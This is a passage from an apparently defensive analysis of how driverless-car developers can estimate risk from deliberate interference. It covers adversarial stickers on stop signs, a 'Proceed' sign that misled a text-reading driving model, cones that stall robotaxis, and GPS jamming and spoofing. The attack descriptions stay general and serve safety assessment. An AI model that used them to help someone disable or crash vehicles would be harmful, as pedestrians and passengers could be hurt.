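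*Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes work at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on driving models that can read text in a scene. A sign with the word "Proceed" made one such model drive through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. Black lettering on neon green failed, but yellow on a darker green worked. The team used simulations and a miniature robotic car, and Ismail does not think the attack necessarily threatens vehicles now on the road.

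Ismail also argues that hiding a stop sign has limited effect because the car will still sense cross traffic and brake. At the junction in the running example, this depends on the lidar detecting the crossing vehicle early enough. Even if it does, the car has still run the stop sign. If no vehicle is crossing, nobody may notice, and a sticker could work many times before it caused an incident that a journalist or police officer would record.

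### Whether real attackers optimise

Attackers have been trying to evade machine learning in computer security for much longer than on the road, often for money. After finding nothing in the incident database, Apruzzese and his co-authors asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that looks for fraudulent websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing samples, which experts then had to sort by hand. The researchers examined some of these samples to find out why. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real attack.

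The experts saw only samples that the detector was unsure about. The detector would have confidently misclassified a well-optimised page, so the experts would never have seen it. The finding is therefore good evidence about ordinary criminals but weaker evidence about the most capable ones.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about software that detects intruders in network traffic. An outsider has no access to the model's gradients and no convenient way to query it, so the most practical attacks are simple changes that require neither. But even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they can still search for changes that work. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, tests the results and builds on the best. The search for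 an effective shadow on a road sign works in much the same way.

Neither field closely resembles interference with cars on the road. A phisher wants to go unnoticed and earns money if the phishing page gets through, whereas someone who puts up a sticker to fool a car has to wait for the right car to pass, has no obvious way to profit, and may well want an audience. If anything, these differences favour simple methods even more strongly, and the methods used in incidents involving driverless taxis have been very simple.

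### Cones, bodies and eggs

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the group, Safe Street Rebel, opposed the expansion of two operators, Waymo and Cruise, and posted a video showing how to place the cones. A reporter from Mission Local joined the activists on their fourth night out in a week and explained that the cars treated cones as sure signs of an emergency. A car with a cone on its bonnet stopped where it was.

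The car then stayed there until a technician came to reset it, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. In a post of 23 July, the group claimed to have stalled two Cruise cars at opposite ends of a block, trapping the traffic between them. One organiser told the American public radio network NPR, in a report on KQED's website, that they chose cones because a car backed by billions of dollars and disabled by a cone was a funny image.

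The cars may have perceived the cones correctly. The weakness was in how they responded, which looks more like an insufficiency of specification than a failure of recognition. An analyst could reasonably have dismissed this condition in June 2023, because cones seldom end up on the bonnets of moving cars unless someone puts them there. But within weeks the protest had millions of views online.

Other people have used their own cars or bodies. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018* draws on a New York Times investigation of police reports from the Phoenix area, where Waymo was testing vans with a human operator on board. In one incident, a man drove his Jeep head-on at a van until the van stopped abruptly. His wife said he found it entertaining to brake hard in front of the vans.

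SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a man in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo carrying three passengers and punched at its windows for six minutes. The car would not move with a person so close, and it drove off as soon as he stepped far enough away. In July 2026, a man in Los Angeles climbed onto a Waymo at a busy junction and tore parts out of it while it stood still and blocked traffic. International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* gives no motive, because the authorities had not offered one.

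The largest recent cluster is in Denver, where Waymo opened its service in September 2026. By late November, the company had recorded about 30 incidents in which the same man stopped his car in front of a Waymo, placed traffic cones around it and threw eggs at it. He placed the cones "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", according to the police report quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. At least one of the cars had a passenger. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that the boxed-in cars did not move and that the man sometimes left the cones behind when he drove away.

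In nearly all these cases the car stopped or stayed still. That can be hazardous, since a stationary car may block an ambulance or leave its passengers within reach of an attacker. But people were exploiting the car's tendency to stop, and most of them could expect nothing worse than a traffic jam, whereas hiding a stop sign from a car risks a side collision at speed. The incidents therefore show that many people will interfere with a driverless car if it is easy and seems fairly harmless, but they are weak evidence about how many would try to make one crash.

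Attacks on the sensors themselves are harder to find in these accounts. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* covers a 2025 case in which a man allegedly jumped onto a car's bonnet on 4 July and placed a cone on its sensors. Prosecutors also accused him of damaging another car's top sensor later that month. The evidence on lights is technical. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that a laser pointer focused on a camera can blind it, which supports a feasibility rating but doesn't show how often people do this to cars in traffic.

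### Satellite navigation, where somebody kept count

Aircraft and cars find their position by timing radio signals from satellites, such as those of the Global Positioning System (GPS). The signals are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (*jamming*) or imitate them to give the receiver a false position (*spoofing*). Spoofing could prevent the stop-sign car from using its map as a backup to the camera.

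Many pilots have faced both since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites an estimate of about 900 affected flights a day. Displays in spoofed aircraft have shown the plane miles from its true position. Ground-proximity systems have issued pull-up warnings at safe altitudes, and some pilots now switch these warnings off.

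The best long series on GPS interference comes from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, which collects flight data from more than 300 operators. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) counts every loss of GPS signal that the aircraft's equipment recorded, whether or not the crew reported it. Latvia's air navigation service publishes how many interference cases are registered in Latvian airspace. Jauns.lv's *Janvārī ievērojami sarucis GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā* (2026) gives the yearly totals, and bb.lv's *В Латвии стало меньше помех GPS, но проблема по-прежнему остаётся масштабной* (2026) continues them to May 2026.

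| Period | GPS losses per 1,000 flights, all regions (IATA) | Interference cases in Latvian airspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 (from August) | |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |
| January to May 2026 | | 510 |

IATA's average rate roughly doubled in four years. The Latvian count rose almost fiftyfold in three, from about two cases a month to more than a hundred. It is a count of reported cases, not a rate per flight, so heavier traffic or more diligent reporting may explain some of the rise, but hardly all of it. The air navigation service says the interference began with the invasion and is most likely connected to it. Latvia's aviation authority says flights remain safe because aircraft carry several independent navigation systems.

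The worldwide average hides other local peaks. In 2023, aircraft over the Middle East lost their signal 92.96 times per 1,000 flights, compared with 29.83 worldwide, according to a working paper presented to regional groups of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. IATA now gives 39.9 worldwide for the same year. Operators sometimes submit data late, which may explain part of the difference. The newest value in such a series is therefore likely to change.

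Short periods can also mislead. Latvia registered 73 cases in January 2026, down from 176 a year earlier, but the total for the first five months fell by only 4.5%. Subtracting January from both years' totals shows that cases in February to May were up by about a fifth on the year before.

IATA's figures count losses of signal, whatever the cause. Solar storms, reflections from buildings and a faulty television transmitter can interrupt reception, and IATA asks airlines to rule out equipment failure before they report interference. The main reason to attribute much of the growth to deliberate interference is that the losses are concentrated around conflict zones, and IATA names military forces as the largest source of such interference. The figures largely omit spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may report a false position instead of losing the signal. IATA is still developing a way to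 count spoofing.

GPS jamming often affects aircraft that are not its target. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medical plane that crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a nearby military jamming exercise had knocked out its GPS. A driverless car near a military site or a port could lose its position in the same way, even if nobody intended to harm it. An analyst who looks only for people with a grudge against driverless cars would miss this source of interference.

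### What goes missing

Aviation also gives some idea of how much interference goes unreported. From January 2023 to September 2024, airlines reported 36,253 interference events to an IATA programme, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights (0.54 for jamming and 0.21 for spoofing; IATA, 2025). The aircraft themselves recorded signal losses at more than fifty times that rate. That ratio is too large to ignore, but it does not measure under-reporting, because some of the losses had natural causes and the two programmes define an event differently.

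Airlines filed about 500 reports a month for spoofing alone. A separate working group estimated that 41,000 flights were spoofed in a single month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). The US Federal Aviation Administration also has no continuous monitoring for jamming, according to government auditors cited by Ryan (2026) in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*.

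Driverless taxi companies have reasons not to report interference with their cars. In Arizona in 2018, many police reports recorded that the van's operator did not want a prosecution, or that Waymo had refused to hand over its video. In one case, a manager showed an officer the footage but would not let him keep it, for fear of disrupting the tests. Waymo denied that it was avoiding bad publicity and said that it reported incidents it considered dangerous. In Denver, the company authorised its investigators to report seven of roughly 30 incidents to the police, so a researcher with only the police files would have found fewer than a quarter of them.

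Whether the company records an incident depends partly on how the attack affects the car. A cone on the bonnet stops the car and brings out a technician, so each successful attack creates a record. If a sticker prevents the network from detecting a stop sign, the log may look like that of a junction without one. The developer might notice if the map data conflicts with the camera data or if someone reviews the footage after a collision, but the image may still seem to show only a dirty sign. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) proposes physical attacks modelled on natural damage, which would be even harder to recognise as deliberate.

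| Kind of record | What it can support | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| News reports and videos | That people do this, and how the car reacted | Anything dull or unnoticed, and any reliable total |
| Police files | Dates, places and sometimes a motive | Incidents the company does not report |
| Company logs | Counts that can be set against distance driven | Signs the car never detected, and the cause of a failure |
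| Research demonstrations | That an attack is feasible, and under which conditions | Whether anyone outside research wants to do it |
| Automatic signal monitoring | Trends by region and year | The cause of a loss, and spoofing that leaves the signal apparently sound |

Counts also need a suitable denominator. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Dividing that by the 30 Denver incidents gives one per nine million miles, but this rate is not meaningful because the miles cover several cities and years, while the incidents come from one man targeting a fleet of just over 100 cars. Because he caused all 30, the incidents are not independent, and the local rate could fall to zero if he moves away or triple if two others copy him.

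### Why an empty record does not mean a low rate

Suppose a developer's cars have driven 10 million kilometres without a recorded sticker attack. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in N kilometres is e^(−λN). This falls to 5% when λ is about 3/N, so the developer could claim with 95% confidence that attacks happen less often than once every 3.3 million kilometres.

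That claim assumes that the developer would have recorded every attack. If it recognises only a share p of them, the limit becomes 3/(pN). If it recognises one attack in fifty, the same clean record rules out only rates above about one attack per 67,000 kilometres. Nobody has measured p for stickers on road signs, so one in fifty is only an illustration.

Assuming a constant rate of interference is worse, and more driving does not fix the problem, partly because fleet sizes change. Nobody could obstruct a Waymo in Denver before the company arrived there, so the earlier record was necessarily empty. A sticker designed for one car model is hardly worth the trouble while that model is rare, but each additional car is another chance for the same sticker to work.

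Motives also change with events. One of the people who threatened Waymo's vans in 2018 cited the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona that March. The cones appeared in San Francisco while officials were deciding whether to let the taxis expand. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several Waymos in June 2025 during demonstrations against immigration enforcement, which were unrelated to how the cars drive. The man in Denver used a car from a fleet that leases to drivers for Lyft, a rival taxi service, but nobody has established why.

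The Latvian figures show how badly a past count can predict the next one. From the 26 cases in 2022, an analyst who assumed a constant rate would have calculated a 95% interval of about 17 to 38 cases a year, but there were 342 in 2023.

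## Replacing the exposure estimate

A developer that can't predict how often people will put stickers on stop signs still has to decide whether its car is safe enough to release. Its acceptance criterion is usually a rate of harm, which it can't calculate without the frequency of stickers. A reasonable guess at that frequency isn't enough, because an attacker also changes most of the other numbers in the calculation.

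### The rate of harm as a product

For one hazard and one triggering condition, the rate of harm is

R = λ × P(T | S) × P(B | S, T) × P(H | S, T, B)

where the vertical bar means "given" and

- *λ* is the rate of the driving situation *S*, here the number of times a year that the fleet approaches a stop sign
- *P(T | S)* is the probability that the trigger *T* is present in that situation, for example that mud covers the sign
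- *P(B | S, T)* is the probability of the hazardous behaviour *B* given the trigger, here that the car fails to stop
- *P(H | S, T, B)* is the probability that this behaviour leads to harm *H*, which depends mainly on the crossing traffic.

The formula keeps crossing traffic in the last factor because an attacker can choose it separately. An analyst could instead count only approaches with vehicles on the crossing road, as an exposure rating under ISO 26262 would.

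For natural conditions, a developer can estimate the two middle factors by counting. Adee and colleagues did this for missed lidar detections, using about 20,000 labelled records from drives near Stuttgart, mostly on motorways. Experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which factors influence others. In this network, weather affects the road surface and the light, these affect reflections, and reflections affect whether the detector misses an object. The team divided the car's surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 metres. For each cell, it counted how often a condition and a miss occurred together, and divided that count by how often the condition occurred.

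Both counts are zero for a sticker that nobody has put up yet, so the method can't produce an estimate. Staged tests can show how the car responds to the sticker, but not how often such stickers will appear. The network would also need new arrows. Weather has no incoming arrows, since snow on a sign doesn't depend on how busy the junction is, but an attacker's decision would need arrows from the traffic, the location, the detector's weaknesses and the developer's own countermeasures.

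The sticker is present on every approach to the sign the attacker chooses until someone removes it, so P(T | S) at that sign rises from nearly zero to 1. Optimising the pattern raises the chance that the car fails to stop, and choosing a dangerous junction raises the chance of harm. The attacker has little influence over how many stop signs the fleet passes in a year, but can pick one that it passes often.

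### One altered sign in an invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A fleet of about 2,000 driverless cars makes 10 million stop-sign approaches a year. Natural conditions make the cars miss one sign per million approaches, perhaps because one approach in 10,000 involves a hard-to-read sign and the cars miss one in 100 of those. Of the missed stops, 2% lead to a conflict, in which a crossing vehicle is so close that somebody has to react to prevent a collision.

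10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.02 = 0.2 conflicts a year

Now somebody puts a sticker on one sign on a route the fleet uses heavily. The cars approach this sign 50 times a day, and the sticker stays up for four days. Its success rate on the vehicle is 0.3. A fifth of the missed stops lead to a conflict because the junction is busy and the view is poor.

50 × 4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 12 conflicts

One attack on the fleet causes as many conflicts as 60 years of natural conditions. If attacks occurred once every 60 years on average, they would contribute as much to the total as natural conditions do.

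The result depends heavily on how long the sticker stays up and how well it works. The table shows how many conflicts one altered sign causes and, in brackets, how many years of natural conditions would cause the same number.

| Miss rate | Sticker up for 1 day | Up for 4 days | Up for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 (2.5 years) | 2 (10 years) | 15 (75 years) |
| 0.3 | 3 (15 years) | 12 (60 years) | 90 (450 years) |
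| 0.9 | 9 (45 years) | 36 (180 years) | 270 (1,350 years) |

The largest figure is unrealistic, because somebody would surely inspect the sign long before the 270th conflict. Suppose that one conflict in five ends in a collision, and that investigators then find the sticker and remove it at once. If *K* is the number of conflicts in the table and *q* is the share that leads to removal, the expected number becomes

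(1 − e^(−qK)) / q

With q = 0.2, the 12 conflicts fall to about 4.5, or 23 years' worth. No sticker can cause more than five on average. A weak sticker that stays up for a day still causes 0.48 conflicts, down from 0.5. This limit holds only if investigators connect the collision with the sign.

Outcomes could also vary widely around the average. When Wang and colleagues drove production cars past altered signs, each pattern worked on a given car either every time or never. If stickers work the same way here, a miss rate of 0.3 means three attacks in ten cause 40 conflicts each and the other seven cause none.

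Even a perfect forecast of the number of attacks would not rescue the usual calculation. Suppose the developer knows that there will be exactly one such attack next year. Of its 10 million approaches, 200 will then be to an altered sign, which is 0.002%. If it multiplies that share by the fleet's usual 2% chance of a conflict, it gets

10,000,000 × 0.00002 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 1.2 conflicts

This is a tenth of the true figure. The developer has multiplied two averages that belong to different junctions. For any two quantities X and Y that vary between approaches,

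average of XY = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

Let X be 1 when the sticker is present and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the chance that a missed stop leads to a conflict. The product of their averages is 0.0000004, while their covariance is 0.0000036, nine times as large. Natural conditions also covary with traffic, but the covariance can be negative, for example when heavy snow keeps drivers at home. An attacker who picks a dangerous junction makes the covariance positive, and one who also picks the time of day makes it larger.

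### Assuming that the trigger is present

Analysts have four main ways to proceed without a natural frequency for the trigger.

| Approach | What takes the place of the frequency | Result for the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the trigger | A probability of 1 | 0.06 conflicts per approach to the altered sign |
| Attack feasibility | A rating of how easy the attack is | Probably "high" for an ordinary sticker |
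| Adversarial risk analysis | A probability from a model of the attacker's choices | A different probability for each defence |
| Break-even rate | An unknown that the analyst solves for | The number of altered signs a year that would break the acceptance criterion |

The analyst can assume the trigger is present and assess the car as if an adversarial patch were already on a road sign. In a HARA, the analyst similarly supposes that a component has failed and asks in which situations the failure would matter. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch. The paper treats the patch as the triggering condition in ISO 21448's model of cause and effect, and doing so requires no estimate of how common patches are.

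*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2023) applies the same idea with attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it. The paper calculates risk from the measured error rates of classifiers on adversarial examples, for three systems that recognise road signs, pneumonia in chest X-rays, and items of clothing. Changes to each image had to stay below a fixed size, and the black-box methods had limited queries. The road-sign figures are therefore success rates on a model for small digital changes. They can help a developer compare classifiers, but the product needs the success rate on the vehicle for a sticker that may be large and conspicuous.

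Assuming that the trigger is present lets engineers measure everything else without predicting what anybody will do. If the car still behaves acceptably with a sticker on every sign, they don't need to estimate how common stickers are.

Few cars will do that well, and a developer cannot compare 0.06 conflicts per approach with an acceptance criterion stated in conflicts per year. The method also can't rank conditions by likelihood, since it assigns a probability of 1 to both a cheap sticker and an expensive laser rig. A developer that applied it to every conceivable condition could never release a car, because no car can cope with a concrete block dropped on it from a bridge. The developer therefore has to choose which conditions to assume, and that again requires judging what people are likely to do.

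### Feasibility in place of probability

A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) gives analysts a structured way to judge how feasible an attack is. In one method from ISO/SAE 21434, the analyst scores the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment that the attack requires. Each score can be supported with evidence, such as the price of a laser or the number of queries needed to produce an adversarial pattern. A lack of past attacks does not lower the rating, which makes it much safer than an estimate based on an empty incident record.

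Analysts can compare feasibility ratings only if they make the same assumptions about the attacker. For example, a sticker that takes an afternoon to make with the network's parameters might take months without them. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues) reviews 42 papers on camera security and classifies the risk of the attacks under ISO/SAE 21434. It finds that the threat models vary, which affects both the feasibility and the impact of an attack, and calls for consistent criteria.

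The more serious danger is that somebody uses the rating as a probability. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, do this openly. They reviewed 56 papers on physical attacks against the perception of automated vehicles and sorted the attacks into eight types. They define the risk of an attack as the likelihood that someone will use it in real life, which excludes the severity of the outcome. They score each type 1, 2/3 or 1/3 for how easy it is to deploy, how well it escapes notice and how little it costs, then multiply the three scores to get the risk.

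A printed image of a road user or another object scores 1, a patch 0.67, camouflage over a whole object 0.44, a specially shaped object 0.33, and electromagnetic interference 0.07. Projected light, lasers and sound each score 0.04. Lasers score low because the equipment costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street. The ranking is sensible as a rough order of priority, and it is consistent with the crude methods that people have used against driverless taxis.

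The scores cannot serve as probabilities. The printed image scores 1, which would mean that an attack with one is certain. If the developer in the example used the patch's score of 0.67 as the probability of the trigger, the product would be about 40,000 conflicts a year. Even the ranking depends on the spacing between the scores. If "medium" were worth 1/2 instead of 2/3, camouflage would score 0.25 and fall behind the specially shaped object, and out of the three attacks that Chakraborty and Chen recommend as priorities.

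The multiplication has a mathematical problem too. Chakraborty and Chen multiply the likelihood of the attack given its deployability by the likelihoods given its stealth and its cost, on the grounds that the three properties are independent. But if they are independent, both in general and among the attacks that people carry out, the correct formula is

P(A | D, S, C) = P(A | D) × P(A | S) × P(A | C) / P(A)²

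In this formula, *D*, *S* and *C* are the three properties, and *P(A)* is the probability of the attack before considering them. The analyst doesn't know this base rate. Chakraborty and Chen describe their values as a subjective first trial and say that obtaining real ones would require a user study. A survey of people's stated willingness to attack cars would be better than nothing, but few people who intend to attack are likely to admit it.

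### An exposure class and a feasibility rating for the same input

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) put both kinds of rating into one procedure by combining a HARA and a TARA for camera perception in cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. Both analyses use the same description of the system but identify hazards and threats separately. They applied the procedure to five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. Adversarial examples fall under lack of robustness.

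In the HARA, the hazard is that a crafted input causes a misclassification and then a crash or a missed detection. This hazard is rated for severity, exposure and controllability. Controllability gets the worst possible rating because the most automated cars have no driver to fall back on. In the TARA, the threat is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network classify the road as empty. Its ratings are high for impact, medium for feasibility because the attacker has to get physically close, and high for the resulting risk.

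The exposure class is hard to interpret for a crafted input. Under ISO 26262 it should describe the driving situation, which here means any road where a misclassification could hurt somebody. Cars spend much of their driving time on such roads, so the class should be high whether or not anyone attacks. If an analyst instead uses it for how often the car will meet a crafted input, it becomes a forecast of attackers' behaviour. For a hazard with the highest severity and the worst controllability, each step down the four exposure classes lowers the Automotive Safety Integrity Level by one, from D to A. An analyst who reasons that attacks are rare could therefore remove most of the engineering requirements without any data to support the estimate.

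The opposite confusion appears in the TARA. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility as medium for an unfamiliar object that makes the network fail, and give "rare input" as the reason. Rarity is a good reason to expect few natural encounters with the object, but it doesn't make the object hard for an attacker to put in the road deliberately, as happens in their threat scenario.

Pavlitska and colleagues also rate the feasibility of slipping manipulated images into the training data as high, above that of the sticker. That might be right for a developer that collects pictures from the internet, but another team could easily reverse the order for a developer that trains only on recordings from its own cars. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, based on their own judgement rather than incident data or the views of several experts. The ratings are adequate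 for their stated aim of finding the weaknesses that most deserve investigation, but they should not be used as numbers for estimating a rate of harm.

*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) draws on a broader literature. It reviews more than 170 papers, covering privacy attacks and model copying as well as adversarial examples, and introduces qualitative measures of each attack's exposure and severity. Because "exposure" here describes an attack, an analyst should not copy such a rating into the exposure column of a HARA. Pavlitska and colleagues note that Grosse and Alahi did not carry out a complete TARA, but a wide survey can better show where evidence is lacking. Grosse and Alahi conclude that the field needs more realistic security evaluations and more studies of whole systems, which better ratings would require.

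Neither assessment uses numbers, which is typical. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (2024) observes that most current approaches to AI risk remain qualitative and often go no further than risk matrices, which are grids that combine a likelihood rating and an impact rating into one grade. A risk matrix has the same weakness as the exposure class, because an analyst still has to choose the likelihood rating.

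### The dispute over probabilities for deliberate acts

Risk analysts had already argued about this problem in connection with terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, American agencies often calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. The harm-rate product has a similar structure. The frequency of altered signs is the threat, the miss rate is the vulnerability, and the chance and severity of a collision make up the consequence.

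Louis Anthony Cox Jr. (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* that this formula ignores correlations between its factors, which is the mistake that reduced 12 conflicts to 1.2. He also objected that the inputs are subjective and ambiguous, and that the calculated risks of different targets cannot simply be added together. A defender who spends money on the highest-scoring targets may therefore spend it badly.

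Suppose one attacker is choosing between two junctions, and a sticker would cause 12 conflicts at the first or 10 at the second. Based on these scores, guarding the first junction would seem to prevent 12 conflicts. But if the attacker sees the guard and moves to the second junction, guarding the first prevents only two.

Cox objected mainly to assigning a probability directly to the act of an intelligent opponent, who plans and adapts. He preferred two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that leaves the least damage. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) further argued that the chance of an attack can depend on decisions the defender bases on the estimate. If a developer rates shadows as unlikely and drops them from its tests, an attacker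 who learns of this has a reason to use a shadow.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defends probabilistic methods but accepts that no single method suits every decision. It treats an attack probability as an expression of the analyst's uncertainty about what the attacker will decide. Experts can estimate this probability by considering the attacker's aims and resources, and revise it as they learn more. Modelling the attacker's best response also requires judgement, because the analyst has to assume what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and real attackers may be impulsive or badly informed.

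Another, practical reply to Cox is that even a developer that refuses to state a probability has to decide whether to spend money on addressing sticker attacks. If it spends nothing, it is acting as if attacks were too rare to matter, and it would be better to write that assumption down so that an assessor can challenge it.

Cox's criticism is convincing against a probability that stays the same whatever the defender does. It is much weaker against a probability estimated for a particular car with particular defences, because that estimate can change when the defences change. Both estimates are still subjective, and the record of road-sign attacks is not yet good enough to remove that subjectivity.

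### Modelling the attacker's choices

"Adversarial Risk Analysis" (Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks, 2009) keeps the probabilities but derives them from the attacker's decision. The defender lists the attacker's options and what the attacker would gain or lose from each. Since the defender doesn't know these values, they give each one a range. A computer draws values from the ranges many times and finds the attacker's best option each time. The share of draws in which an option is best is the defender's probability that the attacker will choose it. The defender repeats this for every defence being considered.

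Another invented example applies the method to the junction. Someone wants to embarrass the operator by filming one of its cars in trouble. A car running a stop sign is worth V points to this person, and a stalled car is worth a fifth of that. A sticker makes the car run the sign with probability 0.3, and a traffic cone on the bonnet always stalls the car. Effort and risk of arrest subtract 20 points for the sticker and five for the cone.

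expected gain from the sticker = 0.3V − 20

expected gain from the cone = 0.2V − 5

The developer assumes V is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The sticker is better than the cone only if V exceeds 150, so this person never chooses it. The person chooses the cone if V is above 25, which has a probability of 75%, and otherwise does nothing.

Now suppose the developer changes the software so that cones no longer stall the car. The sticker is then the attacker's only option, and it is worthwhile if V is above about 67, so its probability rises from zero to a third. Preventing a nuisance has made a much more dangerous attack more likely, which a calculation with fixed attack probabilities could not have shown.

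The same example shows how the method can fail. If V could be as high as 200, the person would choose the sticker in a quarter of cases even with cones available. Nobody has measured V, and the developer has no good reason to prefer 100 to 200. To turn the result into a rate, the developer also has to estimate how many people weigh up such a choice each year. Teenagers who happen to be carrying a skateboard sticker may act without weighing up the choice.

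Adversarial risk analysis is therefore more useful for comparing defences than for estimating harm. A developer can vary the uncertain values and see whether one defence remains better throughout, even when the predicted number of attacks varies enormously. The model takes a lot of work to build, so it will not be worth building for most of the listed conditions.

### The attack rate that breaks the criterion

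A developer can also leave the frequency of attacks unknown and calculate how high it would have to be to matter. If *C* is the acceptance criterion, *N* the rate of harm from natural conditions and *K* the expected harm from one attack, the break-even attack rate is

a* = (C − N) / K

Suppose the criterion for the invented fleet is 0.5 conflicts a year. Natural conditions account for 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for attacks. At 12 conflicts per altered sign, the break-even rate is 0.3 / 12 = 0.025 a year, or one altered sign in 40 years. The earlier figure, one in 60 years, is instead the rate at which attacks do as much harm as natural conditions, and it does not depend on the criterion.

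The assessor then has to judge whether attacks will be rarer than the break-even rate, which is easier than estimating how often they will occur. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart asked how many terrorist attacks the increase in American homeland security spending would have to prevent each year to justify its cost. They found that it would have to prevent more than four a day of the size attempted in New York's Times Square in 2010. A reader doesn't need to know the true rate to judge that attacks would be far rarer than that.

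A break-even rate of one altered sign in 40 years is implausibly low. Even without a confirmed sticker attack in public traffic, and with one man in Denver responsible for about 30 cruder incidents, no developer could credibly promise that its whole fleet would meet fewer than one dangerous sticker in 40 years. The developer would have to reduce the harm from each attack. If a map check lowers the miss rate from 0.3 to 0.001 and someone removes the sticker within a day, one altered sign causes an expected 0.01 conflicts. The break-even rate is then 30 altered signs a year. The developer could defend that rate for some time, as long as the attacker cannot defeat the map.

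The break-even rate is the best of the four approaches for a decision on release because it separates what engineers can test from what nobody knows. Analysts get the value of K by assuming the trigger occurs, and the feasibility rating helps them decide which attacks to calculate first. But the break-even rate can mislead in several ways.

If the calculation gave an intermediate rate, such as one altered sign every two years, reasonable assessors could disagree about whether attacks would be rarer than that. The calculation would clarify what they disagree about but could not resolve the disagreement.

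Separate calculations for each attack also use the same margin more than once. The 0.3 conflicts a year have to cover stickers, shadows, lasers, false signs and everything else on the list, so the real condition is

a₁K₁ + a₂K₂ + … + aₙKₙ ≤ C − N

where each *a* is the rate of one kind of attack and each *K* the expected harm from it. A developer that compares every attack separately with the full margin could accept all of them and still exceed the criterion.

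The rate in the example counts altered signs rather than attackers, so one person who puts up 20 copies of a working sticker at similar junctions would use up 800 years' allowance in an afternoon.

The developer has to recalculate the break-even rate whenever the fleet changes, even if the software and the stickers stay the same. If the fleet grows tenfold in the same city, natural conflicts rise tenfold, and so does the permitted number of conflicts if the criterion is a rate per kilometre. But ten times as many cars also pass each altered sign, so K rises tenfold and the break-even rate remains one altered sign in 40 years. More people will also have encountered the cars and may have a reason to interfere with them. If the fleet instead expands into nine other cities, with the same number of cars in each, K stays the same and the break-even rate rises to one altered sign in four years across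 all ten.

In the hazard analysis, the exposure column can keep its original meaning and describe only how often the car approaches such a junction while traffic is crossing. The induced condition gets its own entry, with a break-even rate in place of the frequency given for a natural condition. For the original invented fleet, the entry would be "one altered sign in 40 years, if the sticker stays up for four days, 50 cars pass it each day, 30% miss the sign and 20% of those meet crossing traffic". An assessor who doubts any of these numbers can replace it and quickly recalculate the rate.

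## Repairing the scenario coverage argument

The altered stop sign now has a break-even rate instead of a frequency, but the developer still has to argue that testing has covered enough of what the car will meet in service. The usual argument is that engineers have tested the known hazardous scenarios, and that the car has driven far enough in representative conditions without a failure to show that unknown ones are rare.

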